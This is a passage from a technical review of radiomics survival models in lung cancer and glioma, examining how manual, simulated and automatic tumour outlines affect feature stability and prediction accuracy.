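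Putz and Fietkau quote the correlations behind this result. Grey-level non-uniformity had a rank correlation with volume of 0.97 in the lung patients and 0.99 in the head and neck patients, and the filtered version had 0.99 in both. When Welch and colleagues corrected the features for volume, they correlated less with volume and predicted survival less well. Compactness had a correlation of only −0.38 with volume and still predicted survival in a Cox model that included volume.

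The finding has limits. In 2014, Aerts and colleagues found that adding their signature to volume raised the C-index from 0.63 to 0.65 in lung cancer, and from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68 in the two head and neck groups. These gains were statistically significant but small. Putz and Fietkau also point out that Welch and colleagues used different software to calculate the features and a different group of head and neck patients. The signature may hold a little information beyond volume, but volume accounts for most of its accuracy.

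This largely explains why the signature changes little when the outline is redrawn. A tumour with a radius of 40 mm has 64 times the volume of one with a radius of 10 mm, so a 20% error in volume is small compared with the differences between tumours. If log volume has a standard deviation of 1 across a cohort and the outline errors in log volume have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is 1/(1 + 0.04), or 0.96, which is close to what the Melbourne comparison found for grey-level non-uniformity.

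It may also explain how the signature came to consist of features that track volume. Aerts and colleagues discarded unstable features before they looked at survival. Features that track volume easily pass a stability test, and they also predict survival because volume does. Welch and colleagues suspected that the selection procedure had worked this way. Compactness, the feature that carried information of its own, also changed most when a second doctor drew the outline.

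If the signature is mostly volume, its C-index should depend little on who draws the masks. Haarburger, Schock and colleagues (2019) had already tested this on LUNG1 in *Radiomic Feature Stability Analysis Based on Probabilistic Segmentations*. They trained a probabilistic U-Net on a different collection of lung scans. This neural network produces many plausible outlines of the same tumour, and they used it to generate up to 1,000 masks for each slice of a LUNG1 scan. They then picked 25 masks per tumour, spread evenly over the range of Dice scores against the doctor's mask, to include both good and poor outlines. The C-index of the four-feature signature was between 0.569 and 0.577 on the 25 sets of masks, compared with 0.574 on the doctors' masks.

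That range is very narrow, but the test was easier than it looks. The team left out 73 of the 422 patients because the network produced empty masks in some of their slices, although errors are likely to be largest in tumours that an algorithm fails to outline. A C-index of 0.574 is also not far above chance, so the signature's accuracy in the patients who remained could not fall much before reaching chance.

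### Three hundred outlines for each patient

Zhovannik, Bontempi and colleagues (2022), in *Segmentation Uncertainty Estimation as a Sanity Check for Image Biomarker Studies*, studied models that don't use this signature. They trained the models on 420 LUNG1 patients and tested them on 227 patients with the same disease from another Dutch cohort, Lung2.

For every patient in both groups, the team randomly deformed the doctor's mask 300 times by computer. No part of the new border could be more than 1.18 mm from the original. This limit came from an earlier study in which several doctors outlined the same lung tumours, and the team considered it a realistic upper limit on disagreement. Because the masks consisted of voxels 1 mm wide, the border could move by about one voxel.

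They then calculated 104 features on each of the 301 masks per patient. To rank them, they defined a sensitivity measure called η (eta):

η = median(IQRᵢ) / IQR(medianᵢ)

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of a set of values. For patient i, IQRᵢ and medianᵢ are the feature's interquartile range and median over the 301 masks. The numerator is the typical amount by which redrawing changes the feature in one patient. The denominator measures how much the feature differs between patients. It uses the interquartile range because, when a model splits patients at the median, the middles of the two halves are the 25th and 75th percentiles. An η of 0 means that redrawing changes nothing, while an η near 1 means that it changes the feature by about the difference between a typical low-risk and a typical high-risk patient.

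η can be converted into an approximate ICC. If the values are normally distributed, the ratio of interquartile ranges equals the ratio of standard deviations, and the ICC is 1/(1 + η²). The four features with the lowest η and the four with the highest were:

| Model | Feature | What it describes | η | Approximate ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Maximum | Brightest voxel in the mask | 0.000 | 1.00 |
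| Stable | Grey-level non-uniformity (dependence matrix) | Dominance of a few grey levels, multiplied by size | 0.011 | 1.00 |
| Stable | Grey-level non-uniformity (runs) | The same, counted in runs | 0.012 | 1.00 |
| Stable | Coarseness | Smoothness of the texture, divided by size | 0.013 | 1.00 |
| Sensitive | Grey-level variance (zones) | Differences in brightness between uniform patches | 0.294 | 0.92 |
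| Sensitive | Run entropy | Disorder in the length and brightness of runs | 0.307 | 0.91 |
| Sensitive | Maximal correlation coefficient | How far neighbouring voxels depend on each other | 0.322 | 0.91 |
| Sensitive | Normalised grey-level non-uniformity (zones) | Dominance of a few grey levels, with size divided out | 0.401 | 0.86 |

Even the most sensitive of the 104 features would have a good ICC by the usual grading, and three of the four would count as excellent. A researcher who kept only features with an ICC above 0.75, a common threshold, would have kept all 104.

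The team fitted one Cox model to the four stable features and another to the four sensitive ones. Each model split the Lung2 patients into high- and low-risk groups at the median risk from LUNG1. On the doctors' original masks, both models separated the two groups significantly, with log-rank p-values of 0.011 for the stable features and 0.012 for the sensitive ones. With only one mask per patient, the two models would have seemed equally good.

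Next the team drew one of the 301 masks at random for every patient in both cohorts, then refitted and retested the models, repeating this 5,000 times. The stable model reached p < 0.05 in 4,508 of these resamplings (90%), and the sensitive model in 1,428 (28.5%).

This is a large difference for borders that moved by about a millimetre. If the mask of the spherical tumour with a 15 mm radius were 1.18 mm too large all the way round, its Dice score against the correct mask would still be 0.89. The median Dice score between the Maastricht and Melbourne outlines was 0.81, so two doctors can disagree by considerably more than the simulation allowed.

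A p-value is a poor measure of accuracy, however, and Zhovannik and colleagues don't report the C-index or hazard ratios for the resamplings. Both models started with p-values of about 0.01, close enough to the 0.05 limit that a moderate loss of accuracy could push many results above it. The simulation also adds error to a doctor's outline that is already an imperfect version of the true border, so the simulated masks are on average worse than a second doctor's mask with a comparable error would be.

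#### How individual patients fared

The team also tested each model with its weights fixed. From the model's 5,000 versions, they chose the one with weights closest to the median. They applied it to all 301 masks of each Lung2 patient and counted how often the patient was placed in each risk group. They measured agreement as the share of masks that led to the more frequent group minus the share that led to the other. If 90% of a patient's masks lead to "high risk" and 10% to "low risk", the agreement is 80%.

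With the stable features, 90% of patients reached at least 80% agreement in their risk group across the outlines, but only half did with the sensitive features. For the other half, the risk group depended noticeably on which of several nearly identical outlines the software received.

If the risk scores and their errors are normally distributed, agreement below 80% in half of the patients corresponds to an ICC of roughly 0.78 for the final score. That is lower than the approximate ICC of any of the four features in the model. A score can be less reliable than the features it combines when they are strongly correlated and the model gives some of them opposite signs, because the true differences between patients then partly cancel and the errors may not. Li and Ryan's counterexamples with two correlated predictors showed related distortions.

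Averaging each patient's risk score over the 5,000 mask resamplings helped a little. The stable model then had a p-value of 0.012, about the same as on the original masks. The sensitive model had a p-value of 0.1, which was lower than in its typical single resampling but no longer significant.

#### Stability or size?

There is some doubt about what the comparison measured, because three of the four stable features are largely measures of tumour size, as in the signature of Aerts and colleagues. Both versions of grey-level non-uniformity grow in proportion to the number of voxels in the mask, and coarseness falls in inverse proportion to it. None of the four sensitive features scales with size in this way, and one of them is grey-level non-uniformity with size divided out.

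The two models therefore differ both in the stability of their features and in how much information those features carry about tumour volume. The sensitive model may have failed more often because its features change with the outline, or because it lacked volume, the strongest predictor, and its original result was weak and partly accidental. Testing one model fitted to volume alone and another fitted to stable features unrelated to size would have helped to separate these explanations, but Zhovannik and colleagues tested neither. They do convincingly show their main point, that a significant result on one set of masks can be fragile.

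### Keeping only the stable features

One remedy is to measure how stable each feature is before building a model and drop the unstable ones. Haarburger and colleagues and Zhovannik and colleagues both proposed similar methods. In Haarburger and colleagues' version, a network generates many masks per patient, and the researchers discard features with a low ICC and average the rest over all the masks before fitting the model.

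Müller-Franzes, Nebelung and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability as a Precondition for Trust*, tested the selection step on five public collections of lung, liver, kidney and brain tumours. They trained a neural network to generate 100 extra outlines for each tumour. Two radiologists reviewed 40 tumours from each collection and found that the network's outlines varied where a person would also hesitate and stayed consistent where the border was clear. In one lung collection, where four doctors had outlined every tumour, the network's outlines gave ICCs similar to the doctors' for the more stable half of the features and lower ICCs for the least stable ones.

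Only two of the collections, LUNG1 (421 patients) and a set of MRI scans from 335 patients with brain tumours, had survival data. For each, the team built Cox models from three pools of features: the 77 with an ICC above 0.99, all 439, and the 25 with an ICC below 0.75. They tested each model on patients not used to train it, using the doctors' masks and the 100 generated ones.

| Pool of features | Mean C-index, lung CT | Mean C-index, brain MRI |
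|---|---|---|
| ICC above 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| All features | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ICC below 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Restricting the pool to the most stable features raised the mean C-index by 0.02 in lung cancer and 0.01 in brain tumours, and results varied somewhat less from test to test. The gain was statistically significant only in the lung patients (p < 0.001). This p-value is probably too low, because the team compared many C-indices that all came from the same 421 people. It is evidence that the gain recurs when these patients' masks are redrawn, but not that it would recur in new patients.

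The 25 unstable features performed clearly worse, but this may be partly because the model had only 25 features to choose from instead of 439. A threshold of 0.99 is so strict that size measures are likely to pass it and most other features are not, so the improvement may again come from steering the model towards size. The study has no model based on tumour size alone to test this.

#### Which features are stable?

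Studies so far disagree about which features are stable, even for the same patients. Kothari and colleagues found that texture features based on runs and on uniform zones were among the most stable in LUNG1, and that first-order features such as the mean were among the least. Haarburger and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the same collection, with ICCs as low as 0.2 for some zone features and mostly above 0.9 for first-order ones. Müller-Franzes and colleagues saw no consistent pattern by type of feature and recommend checking each feature individually.

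Differences in method could explain this. In Melbourne a doctor redrew the tumours in three dimensions, and the eight corrected masks show how large the disagreements could be. The probabilistic network worked slice by slice, and its masks varied mostly along uncertain edges. The two teams also prepared the scans differently before calculating the features. Stability seems to depend on how the outlines vary as well as on the feature, so a list of stable features based on doctors' disagreements may not apply to an algorithm's masks.

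Feature stability also depends on the type of tumour. Kothari and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Pavic and colleagues in which 90% of features were stable (an ICC above 0.8) in lung cancer, 59% in head and neck cancer and 36% in mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung that grows as a thin, irregular sheet.

#### Stable is not the same as informative

A feature's stability does not by itself show that it predicts survival. CT slice thickness would have an ICC of 1 however the tumour was outlined, but it would predict nothing about the patient. In the study by Zhovannik and colleagues, the brightest voxel in the mask had an η of exactly 0, because in at least half of the patients the middle half of the masks all contained the same brightest voxel. This made it the most stable of 104 features, but that is no reason to expect it to be among the best predictors.

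An unstable feature can also be worth keeping. Random error multiplies a feature's log hazard ratio per standard deviation of the measured values by about √ICC. A feature with a true hazard ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation and an ICC of 0.6 would still have a measured hazard ratio of about 1.37, compared with 1.20 for a feature with a true hazard ratio of 1.2 and an ICC of 0.99. Discarding every feature with an ICC below 0.75 would remove the better predictor.

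Cama, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentation variability and radiomics stability for predicting triple-negative breast cancer subtype*, make this objection with data. Rather than predict survival, they tried to identify triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive subtype, on the MRI scans of 244 women, 71 of whom had it. They made seven altered versions of each manual mask, three too small and four too large. The mean Dice score against the manual masks ranged from 0.81 to 0.40, with the lowest score for a version that replaced the outline with a plain ellipsoid. For each version they selected features and trained new models, repeating this over 130 random splits of the patients into training and test groups.

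The models trained on manual masks had a mean AUC of 0.673. The ellipsoid gave 0.671, the other oversized masks gave 0.685 to 0.696, and masks that were too small gave 0.645 to 0.659. The tissue around a breast tumour may carry some information about its subtype, which would explain why masks that included it had a small advantage.

Four features were among the most useful on the manual masks and on all four kinds of oversized mask. As the masks got worse, the average ICC of these features against the manual masks fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and two would have failed a threshold of 0.9. Their ordinary correlation with the manual-mask values mostly stayed higher than the ICC. Cama and colleagues argue that correlation is the more relevant measure for prediction. If an oversized outline raised a feature by exactly one standard deviation in every patient, the ICC would drop to 0.67 because the values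 no longer agreed, but the correlation would still be 1 and a refitted model would predict just as well.

An unchanged model that used only this feature and a median cut-off would put about a third of all patients on the other side of the cut-off. The ICC is therefore the right measure for a hospital that applies a finished model to a new kind of mask, and correlation is right for a researcher who trains a model from scratch. Much of the disagreement about selecting features by stability comes from confusing these two situations.

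The breast cancer result is also less reassuring than it seems. Cama and colleagues chose their final features by counting how often each one had been influential across the 130 divisions, then tested the models on the same divisions. Every patient therefore helped to choose the features used to classify her, which tends to inflate the AUC. Before this selection, the AUC was 0.575 on the manual masks and 0.524 on the ellipsoids, not much better than guessing. Cama and colleagues concede that outline errors might have mattered more if the features had predicted the subtype better.

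They also describe a study by Hatamikia and colleagues that suggests the opposite. Its models predicted whether chemotherapy before surgery would destroy the tumour in 37 women with triple-negative breast cancer. Slightly dilating the masks lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.35 in one case, and a slight random change to the contour lowered it from 0.83 to 0.45 in another. Both lower values are worse than chance, and with so few patients and a single split into training and test groups, much of the drop is probably noise.

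## Lung cancer models built on automatic outlines or on none

The lung masks compared above came from doctors or from software that imitated small disagreements between doctors. A hospital that wants a risk score for every patient would more likely use a segmentation network, which can also mistake a blood vessel for a tumour or miss the tumour entirely. Some teams have tested survival models on masks from such networks, and others have tested models that use no tumour mask.

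### The Milan comparison

In *Application of nnU-Net for Automatic Segmentation of Lung Lesions on CT Images*, Ferrante, Rinaldi and colleagues (2022) tested nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network that adapts its own settings to the data. They trained it on 629 patients, 217 with advanced lung cancer from their hospital in Milan and 412 from LUNG1. They ran it on 270 other Milan patients who had undergone surgery for earlier-stage disease and whose tumours radiologists had outlined by hand. The automatic outline overlapped the radiologists' outline at least slightly in 91% of these patients, and the mean Dice score among those 91% was 0.72.

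Before the survival analysis, if the network had marked several regions, the team kept the one that best matched the reference mask. They then removed every patient whose Dice score was below 0.3, which left 242 patients with a mean Dice score of 0.78. The team describes this procedure as a simulation of the radiologist, who would reject a mask on the wrong structure. This is reasonable, but it means that the survival results apply to automatic masks that somebody has checked. A hospital that didn't check the masks would also produce risk scores for patients like the 28 who were removed.

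Even the remaining masks changed many features. Of 153 radiomic features, only 51 had a good or excellent ICC between manual and automatic masks, and 29 had a poor one. By comparison, the median ICC between the Maastricht and Melbourne doctors was 0.90. The Milan team left out some features that depend directly on the number of voxels. These are usually among the most stable, which may explain part of the difference.

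The team predicted whether each patient would live longer than five years, as 132 of the 242 did. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and trained it separately on manual and automatic masks, making this a refitted comparison. The model used the radiomic features, 2,048 "deep" features from a neural network pretrained on other images, or both. The team measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on nine tenths of the patients and predicts the rest, repeating this for each tenth.

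| Input to the survival model | Accuracy, manual masks | Accuracy, automatic masks |
|---|---|---|
| Radiomic features | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deep features | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Predicting long survival for everyone would have been right for 55% of patients. No difference between manual and automatic masks was statistically significant. The team chose the type of model and its settings using only manual masks, which should have favoured the manual masks if anything.

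Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the masks disagree mostly at the tumour's edge, while the features that matter for survival might describe the voxels inside, which the disagreement affects less. They did not test this, but one could calculate the features on a shrunken core of each tumour and see whether the model predicts survival as well.

There are some reasons for doubt. The average tumour in this group had a volume of 38.5 cm³. For a sphere of that size, a Dice score of 0.78 could mean that the border is 3.4 mm too far out and more than a third of the mask lies outside the tumour. In one patient, the network left out a faint rim that the radiologist had included, and the Dice score was 0.43. Refitting is another possible explanation, because a model trained on automatic masks can rely on the one-third of features that hardly changed.

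### What a non-significant difference can show

The deep features show how noisy the Milan results are. The network calculated them from everything inside a box centred on the mask. The box was about 22 cm on each side, large enough to cover most of the chest. Replacing a manual mask with an automatic one only moves the centre of the box, usually by a little, so the network should have received nearly the same images both times. Accuracy still rose from 0.65 to 0.78, or about 31 more patients predicted correctly. Chance is a much more likely explanation for this rise than better outlines.

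That gap was not statistically significant either. The 95% confidence interval around a non-significant difference includes zero, so the interval around this one must extend at least 13 percentage points in each direction. If the comparison of radiomic features was equally imprecise, its result is compatible with automatic masks making the model 8 points worse or 18 points better. The study is therefore evidence against a very large loss of accuracy in patients whose masks someone has checked, but it can't rule out a loss that would matter to a hospital.

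To show that two kinds of mask are interchangeable, researchers must set in advance the largest difference they would accept, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. *Radiomics Prediction of Muscle Invasion in Bladder Cancer Using Semi-Automatic Lesion Segmentation* does this for a diagnostic model, with a margin of 0.05 in AUC. In the external patients, the models on manual and semi-automatic masks had AUCs of 0.894 and 0.892, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to 0.048, just inside the margin.

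If two survival models are equally accurate overall, but only one of them is right for a fifth of patients, a study would need roughly 700 patients to have an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies are within five percentage points of each other. The Milan study had 242 patients.

Byun, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic Evidence for Artificial Intelligence-Derived PET Tumour-Burden Biomarkers in Cancer*, reviewed 35 reports and found several in which automatic and expert measurements predicted outcomes similarly, but none of these results established equivalence. One example involved 106 patients investigated for suspected lung cancer and used total lesion glycolysis, the tumour's volume on PET multiplied by its average uptake, as the predictor. For each tenfold increase, the hazard ratio for death was 1.64 (1.21 to 2.21) with automatic masks and 1.54 (1.14 to 2.07) with manual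 ones. Both estimates come from the same patients, so the overlap of their intervals is weak evidence about the difference between them, and the original study did not report an interval for that difference.

Two models can also perform similarly because both predict poorly. In a melanoma study in the same review, models built on automatic and manual outlines had AUCs of 0.42 and 0.40 for two-year progression-free survival. Both are worse than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5, and the difference was not significant.

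Ranghiero, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) used nnU-Net masks for 91 patients with advanced lung cancer in *Radiogenomic approach combining CT-based radiomics and liquid biopsy improves prognostic stratification*, a later study from the same Milan institute. The team justifies the automatic masks by citing the 2022 finding of no significant differences in the radiomic models. But the 2022 survival analysis covered patients with operable tumours, whereas 87 of these 91 had stage IV disease, which had spread to other parts of the body. The new risk score raised the C-index for survival from 0.62 with clinical data alone to 0.73, but without manual masks for comparison, there is no way to know how much the choice of mask contributed to that result.

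### Tumour size from automatic masks

An automatic mask may be good enough for measuring a tumour's size even if it changes the texture features. Primakov, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection and segmentation of non-small cell lung cancer computed tomography images*, developed a network with a median Dice score of 0.82 in 236 patients outside the training data. They then measured each tumour's largest diameter and volume on expert and automatic masks in two other groups of patients with survival data. For each measure and each kind of mask, they split the patients at the median and compared the survival of the two halves with a log-rank test.

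| Patients | Measure | p-value, expert masks | p-value, automatic masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNG1 (419) | Diameter | 0.0003 | <0.0001 |
| LUNG1 (419) | Volume | 0.0017 | <0.0001 |
| Stanford (137) | Diameter | 0.0038 | 0.0031 |
| Stanford (137) | Volume | 0.031 | 0.013 |

Primakov and colleagues conclude that the automatic masks have more prognostic power. All four comparisons favour them, but the differences may be due to chance. The volume p-values for the Stanford patients correspond to test statistics of 2.16 and 2.48, a difference of 0.32. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.6 if the two kinds of mask put a tenth of the patients in different halves. The same check isn't possible for LUNG1 because the table gives only an upper limit for the automatic p-values.

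The automatic masks had another advantage, because at least 463 of the 556 patients in the survival analysis had also been used to train the network. Both groups with survival data came from the pool of 1,092 patients from which the team drew its training set, and the team held back only 93 of the pool for testing. The network never received survival data, so it could not have learned to draw outlines that predict death. But it had learned from these patients' expert masks, and its masks for new patients would probably be worse.

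Automatic measurements may still predict survival slightly better, because doctors' outlines probably contain more random error. When seven specialists each outlined the same 25 tumours for Primakov and colleagues, the median Dice score was 0.81 between different specialists and 0.88 between two attempts by the same specialist. The network always produces the same outline for the same scan. Because it was trained on many doctors' outlines, it may also reproduce what those outlines have in common rather than one doctor's habits. In a separate comparison, the radiologists and radiation oncologists preferred the automatic outline in 59% of cases.

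Size also tolerates larger border errors than texture does. In the external patients, only about 63% of the automatic and expert borders lay within 1.18 mm of each other. Errors no larger than that had made Zhovannik and colleagues' sensitive model fail in most resamplings. The results of Primakov and colleagues are evidence only for automatic diameter and volume.

Like the Milan study, this one adapted to each kind of mask, in this case by using that kind's own median volume as the cut-off. The results therefore don't show how well automatic volumes would work with a cut-off from expert masks.

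PET scans give similar results for tumour size, but not for the distance between lesions. Auriac, Lemoudda and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Metabolic Activity Measured by [18F]FDG PET/CT Predicts Survival*, compared automatic and expert masks in 100 patients with advanced lung cancer. The mean Dice score was 0.90, partly because both methods kept only voxels above the same uptake threshold. Four of the five features calculated from the masks predicted survival similarly with either method. The exception was the largest distance between two lesions. A single missed or false lesion far from the others can change this distance greatly while barely affecting the total volume.

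### What happens without a tumour mask

Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026), in *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, ran a benchmark to find which parts of a prediction model matter most. They trained on 338 LUNG1 patients and tested on the other 84 and on 211 patients from a collection they call LUNG2. The tasks included predicting whether a tumour was larger than the median, whether its stage was early or advanced, and whether the patient would be alive after two years.

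Every model worked in two stages. First, one of five extractors turned the scan into a list of numbers. Two of the extractors calculated radiomic features, either slice by slice or for the whole tumour. The other three were foundation models, large networks trained on vast image collections to produce general-purpose descriptions of images. Curia and Curia-2 were trained on medical scans, and DINOv3 on ordinary pictures. In the second stage, one of seven standard methods, such as a random forest or logistic regression, made a prediction from those numbers. Six of the seven applied to the yes-or-no tasks.

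A foundation model divides each slice into square patches and describes every patch. Depending on the mask, Neukirch and colleagues combined the patch descriptions from the tumour, the lungs or the whole slice. Radiomic features always needed the tumour mask. The team scored each combination of choices by the lower of its AUCs in the two test groups. To measure the influence of each choice, they compared combinations that differed only in that choice and averaged the gap in AUC between the best and worst options.

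| Choice | Options | Tumour volume | Tumour stage | Two-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (tumour, lungs or none) | 3 | 0.418 | 0.176 | 0.089 |
| Classifier | 6 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.129 |
| Extractor | 5 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.110 |
| How to combine slices | 3 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| How to combine patches | 2 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.060 |

The mask helped most with predicting tumour volume and stage. The volume result is almost circular, because the team calculated the correct volumes from the same masks that the models received. It also makes sense that the mask helped with stage, which depends partly on tumour size. For survival, the choice of classifier seems to matter more than the mask.

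That last comparison is misleading, because the gap between the best and worst option grows with the number of options even when they all work equally well. If results vary only at random, the average gap is 1.13 standard deviations with two options, 1.69 with three and 2.53 with six. Dividing the survival gaps by these numbers gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the mask, the classifier and both ways of combining, as one would expect if none of these choices consistently affected survival prediction. For volume and stage, the same calculation gives 0.25 and 0.10 for the mask but only about 0.04 for the other three, so the mask clearly had an effect there.

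The survival test was also too small to detect modest effects. Only 63 of the 211 external patients had a two-year survival label, so an AUC of 0.55 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. Neukirch and colleagues recommend Curia with a tumour mask and the CatBoost classifier as a safe default, but this combination had a survival AUC of 0.543, barely above chance.

Two different datasets are called LUNG2. Neukirch and colleagues use the name for NSCLC-Radiogenomics, a public collection that Primakov and colleagues list as the Stanford dataset, while Zhovannik and colleagues use it for a Dutch cohort. The median tumour volume in NSCLC-Radiogenomics is 8 cm³, compared with 39 cm³ in LUNG1, so results from one LUNG2 don't carry over to the other.

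#### Having a mask and having a good one

All the tumour masks in the benchmark came with the public datasets, and the reference outlines for each patient came from a single annotator. The benchmark therefore measures how much a model gains from an expert tumour mask over a lung mask or no mask, but not how much it loses when the tumour mask is poor. The foundation models use the mask only to select patches, so small border errors would probably affect them little. Curia divides each slice into a 32 by 32 grid of patches, so on a slice 50 cm wide each patch is about 1.6 cm across, and moving the border by 2 mm would change the selection only slightly.

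Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Vision-Language Reinforcement Enables Scalable On-Demand Analysis across Diverse Clinical Tasks*, come closer to testing the quality of the masks. Their segmentation model, SyRe, outlines whatever structure a user names in a text prompt. They used SyRe and an earlier model of this kind, BiomedParse, to outline tumours in 1,110 patients in five groups, including LUNG1. They then added radiomic features from each model's masks to a survival model based on clinical data. Features from SyRe's masks improved the C-index by 8.5% to 37.2% over clinical data alone and outperformed those from BiomedParse's masks in every group.

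Mask quality can therefore affect survival prediction even when researchers build a separate model for each kind of mask. But the gap in quality was large here, with a mean Dice score of 0.878 for SyRe and 0.384 for BiomedParse on the 50 types of structure in Wang and colleagues' own benchmark that both models cover. Survival prediction might not differ noticeably between two segmentation networks of similar quality.

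### The case for models that need no mask

If a model needs no tumour mask, an outline error can't affect its prediction. *Segmentation-Free Outcome Prediction from Head and Neck Cancer PET/CT Images* leaves the mask out for the usual reasons that manual outlining is subjective, slow and prone to error. Some entries in the head and neck cancer competitions also predict without a mask. In Milan, the network failed badly on one tumour in ten. A model that uses the whole scan would at least have given those patients a prediction that didn't depend on a misplaced outline.

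A stronger argument is that a tumour mask discards useful information. Survival also depends on the state of the lungs, the spread of the disease and general health, all of which may be visible elsewhere on the scan. In a PET study, Auriac and colleagues found that patients whose brains took up less of the radioactive sugar died sooner, even after adjustment for tumour volume, stage, smoking and physical condition. A model confined to the tumour could not have used this. The finding supports looking beyond the tumour but not giving up segmentation, because the team measured brain uptake with an automatic mask.

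*Cross-Modality Masked Learning for Survival Prediction in ICI Treated NSCLC Patients* (2025) describes a model for lung cancer patients on immunotherapy that receives a central block of the CT scan, 36 cm on each side, with no tumour outline. Its C-index for overall survival was 0.604 from the images alone, 0.645 from clinical data alone and 0.705 from both, so the images seem to add information to the clinical data. The study included no version with a tumour mask, so it does not show whether a mask would have added more.

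The benchmark also offers some support for dropping the tumour mask. Curia-2 with a lung mask and logistic regression had a survival AUC of 0.616, the second-best of all combinations, while the best tumour-mask combination in the team's overall top 15 reached 0.607. Lung masks are easier to produce automatically than tumour masks, and the team produced them that way for LUNG2. But the same lung-mask model had an AUC of only 0.535 for stage, one of the strongest known predictors of survival. With a few hundred combinations and 63 external patients, some would score well by luck. Neukirch and colleagues singled out this combination based on its results in the test patients and had no third group to confirm it in.

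Medians over many combinations are less sensitive to such luck. For two-year survival, the tumour mask had the highest median, followed by the lung mask and then the full scan. Neukirch and colleagues think this is because features from the tumour capture signs such as dead tissue and irregular borders more cleanly than features from the whole image.

The tumour's small size relative to the scan may also explain it. The 14 cm³ tumour in the worked example would fill about 0.03% of the 36 cm block. Without a mask, a network has to learn from survival data alone which tiny part of the image matters most. The advantage of a mask should shrink as the number of training patients grows, but 338 patients is a small number for this task.

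Dropping the mask also makes errors harder to find. A doctor can see at once when a mask covers a blood vessel instead of the tumour, but has no outline to check when a network without a mask bases its prediction on the wrong part of the chest.

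## Glioma models compared on manual and automatic outlines

The lung signature kept its accuracy on redrawn outlines largely because it measured tumour volume, but volume predicts survival less well in gliomas. In *Radiomics Outperforms Conventional Tumor Volume in Prognostic Stratification Across Independent Glioma Cohorts*, Hashim, Jalal and colleagues (2026) measured volume on automatic masks in 581 patients with glioblastoma. Its C-index for survival was 0.504, no better than guessing. A glioma model therefore has to rely more on shape and texture, which change more when somebody redraws the outline.

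Hashim and colleagues nevertheless got a working risk score from automatic masks, while a team studying recurrent gliomas got no useful prediction from them.

### Recurrent glioma treated with immunotherapy

In *Comparative analysis of deep learning and radiomic signatures for overall survival prediction*, Wan, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) studied 154 patients who received immunotherapy after their high-grade glioma came back. They tried to predict whether each patient would live for at least a year after starting immunotherapy, as 64 did.

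Two radiologists outlined the tumours by hand on three types of MRI image. The automatic masks came from SegResNet, a neural network that the team first trained on public scans and then fine-tuned on 100 of their own patients. Of those 100, 73 were also in the survival study, so the network had learned from the radiologists' outlines of nearly half the cohort. This overlap should have favoured the automatic masks, and so should the team's exclusion of five patients whose automatic masks were unsatisfactory.

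The team calculated 2,553 features from each kind of mask and trained a separate support vector machine, a standard classification method, on each set, so this is a refitted comparison. They tested the models by ten-fold cross-validation, then repeated the procedure with only the features that had an ICC above 0.75 between manual and automatic masks, about half of the total.

| Features | Test AUC, manual masks | Test AUC, automatic masks |
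|---|---|---|
| All | 0.662 (0.540 to 0.784) | 0.471 (0.385 to 0.557) |
| Stable features only | 0.700 (0.598 to 0.802) | 0.554 (0.469 to 0.639) |

The gains from dropping unstable features, 0.04 and 0.08, are well within the margin of error. A model using only age and a genetic marker (MGMT methylation, which makes chemotherapy more effective) had an AUC of 0.610, so even the best radiomic model may not have improved on information already in the patient's records.

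A neural network that received the whole brain scan without a mask reached 0.700, the same as the best radiomic model. It still depended on outlines indirectly, because the team built it from the half of SegResNet that analyses the image, and SegResNet had been trained on outlines.

### Why treated tumours are hard to outline

In *Auto-segmentation of Adult-Type Diffuse Gliomas* (Wan, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the segmentation network had a median Dice score of 0.729 in 97 test patients. The median was 0.807 for newly diagnosed tumours and 0.698 for recurrent ones, and a quarter of the recurrent tumours scored below 0.558. The 81 recurrent tumours in this test and the 73 used for fine-tuning add up to 154, so the 0.698 median probably describes the part of the survival cohort not used for fine-tuning.

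Contrast agent brightens places where blood vessels leak, and before treatment these are mostly tumour. Surgery leaves a cavity with blood and healing tissue along its wall, which can also look bright, and radiotherapy can damage healthy vessels until they leak. The remaining tumour may be a thin rim or a few small spots. The network failed to label one tumour that lay inside a surgical cavity and another that was small and faint. Most public training scans were taken before surgery, so they include few such cases.

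Other programs have the same problem. Slachta and colleagues list Dice scores for the program Raidionics of 0.85 before surgery and 0.41 soon after it. Another program, HD-GLIO, scores 0.86 on bright tumour regions larger than 1 cm³ and 0.40 on smaller ones. Newer networks do better on average. *Pre- and Post-Treatment Glioma Segmentation with the Medical Imaging Segmentation Toolkit* (2025) reported a mean Dice score of 0.78 for the bright part of the tumour across scans from before and after treatment, but the standard deviation was 0.28, so some masks must have been almost useless.

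A radiologist who graded the 97 test patients' masks on a five-point scale saw little difference between the two kinds, giving the manual masks an average of 3.64 and the automatic ones 3.57. In the survival study, the volumes from the two kinds of mask also had similar distributions. This is weak evidence that they agreed for individual patients, because swapping two patients' volumes would leave the distribution unchanged.

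### Can outline errors explain the gap?

Each of the ten test groups contained about 15 patients, typically nine who died within a year and six who didn't. That leaves only 54 pairs for calculating an AUC, so the intervals in the table are wide. Wan and colleagues report no test of the difference between the masks. If the two AUCs were independent, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.19 would run roughly from 0.04 to 0.34. The real uncertainty may be larger because the ten training sets overlap. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true loss could be small.

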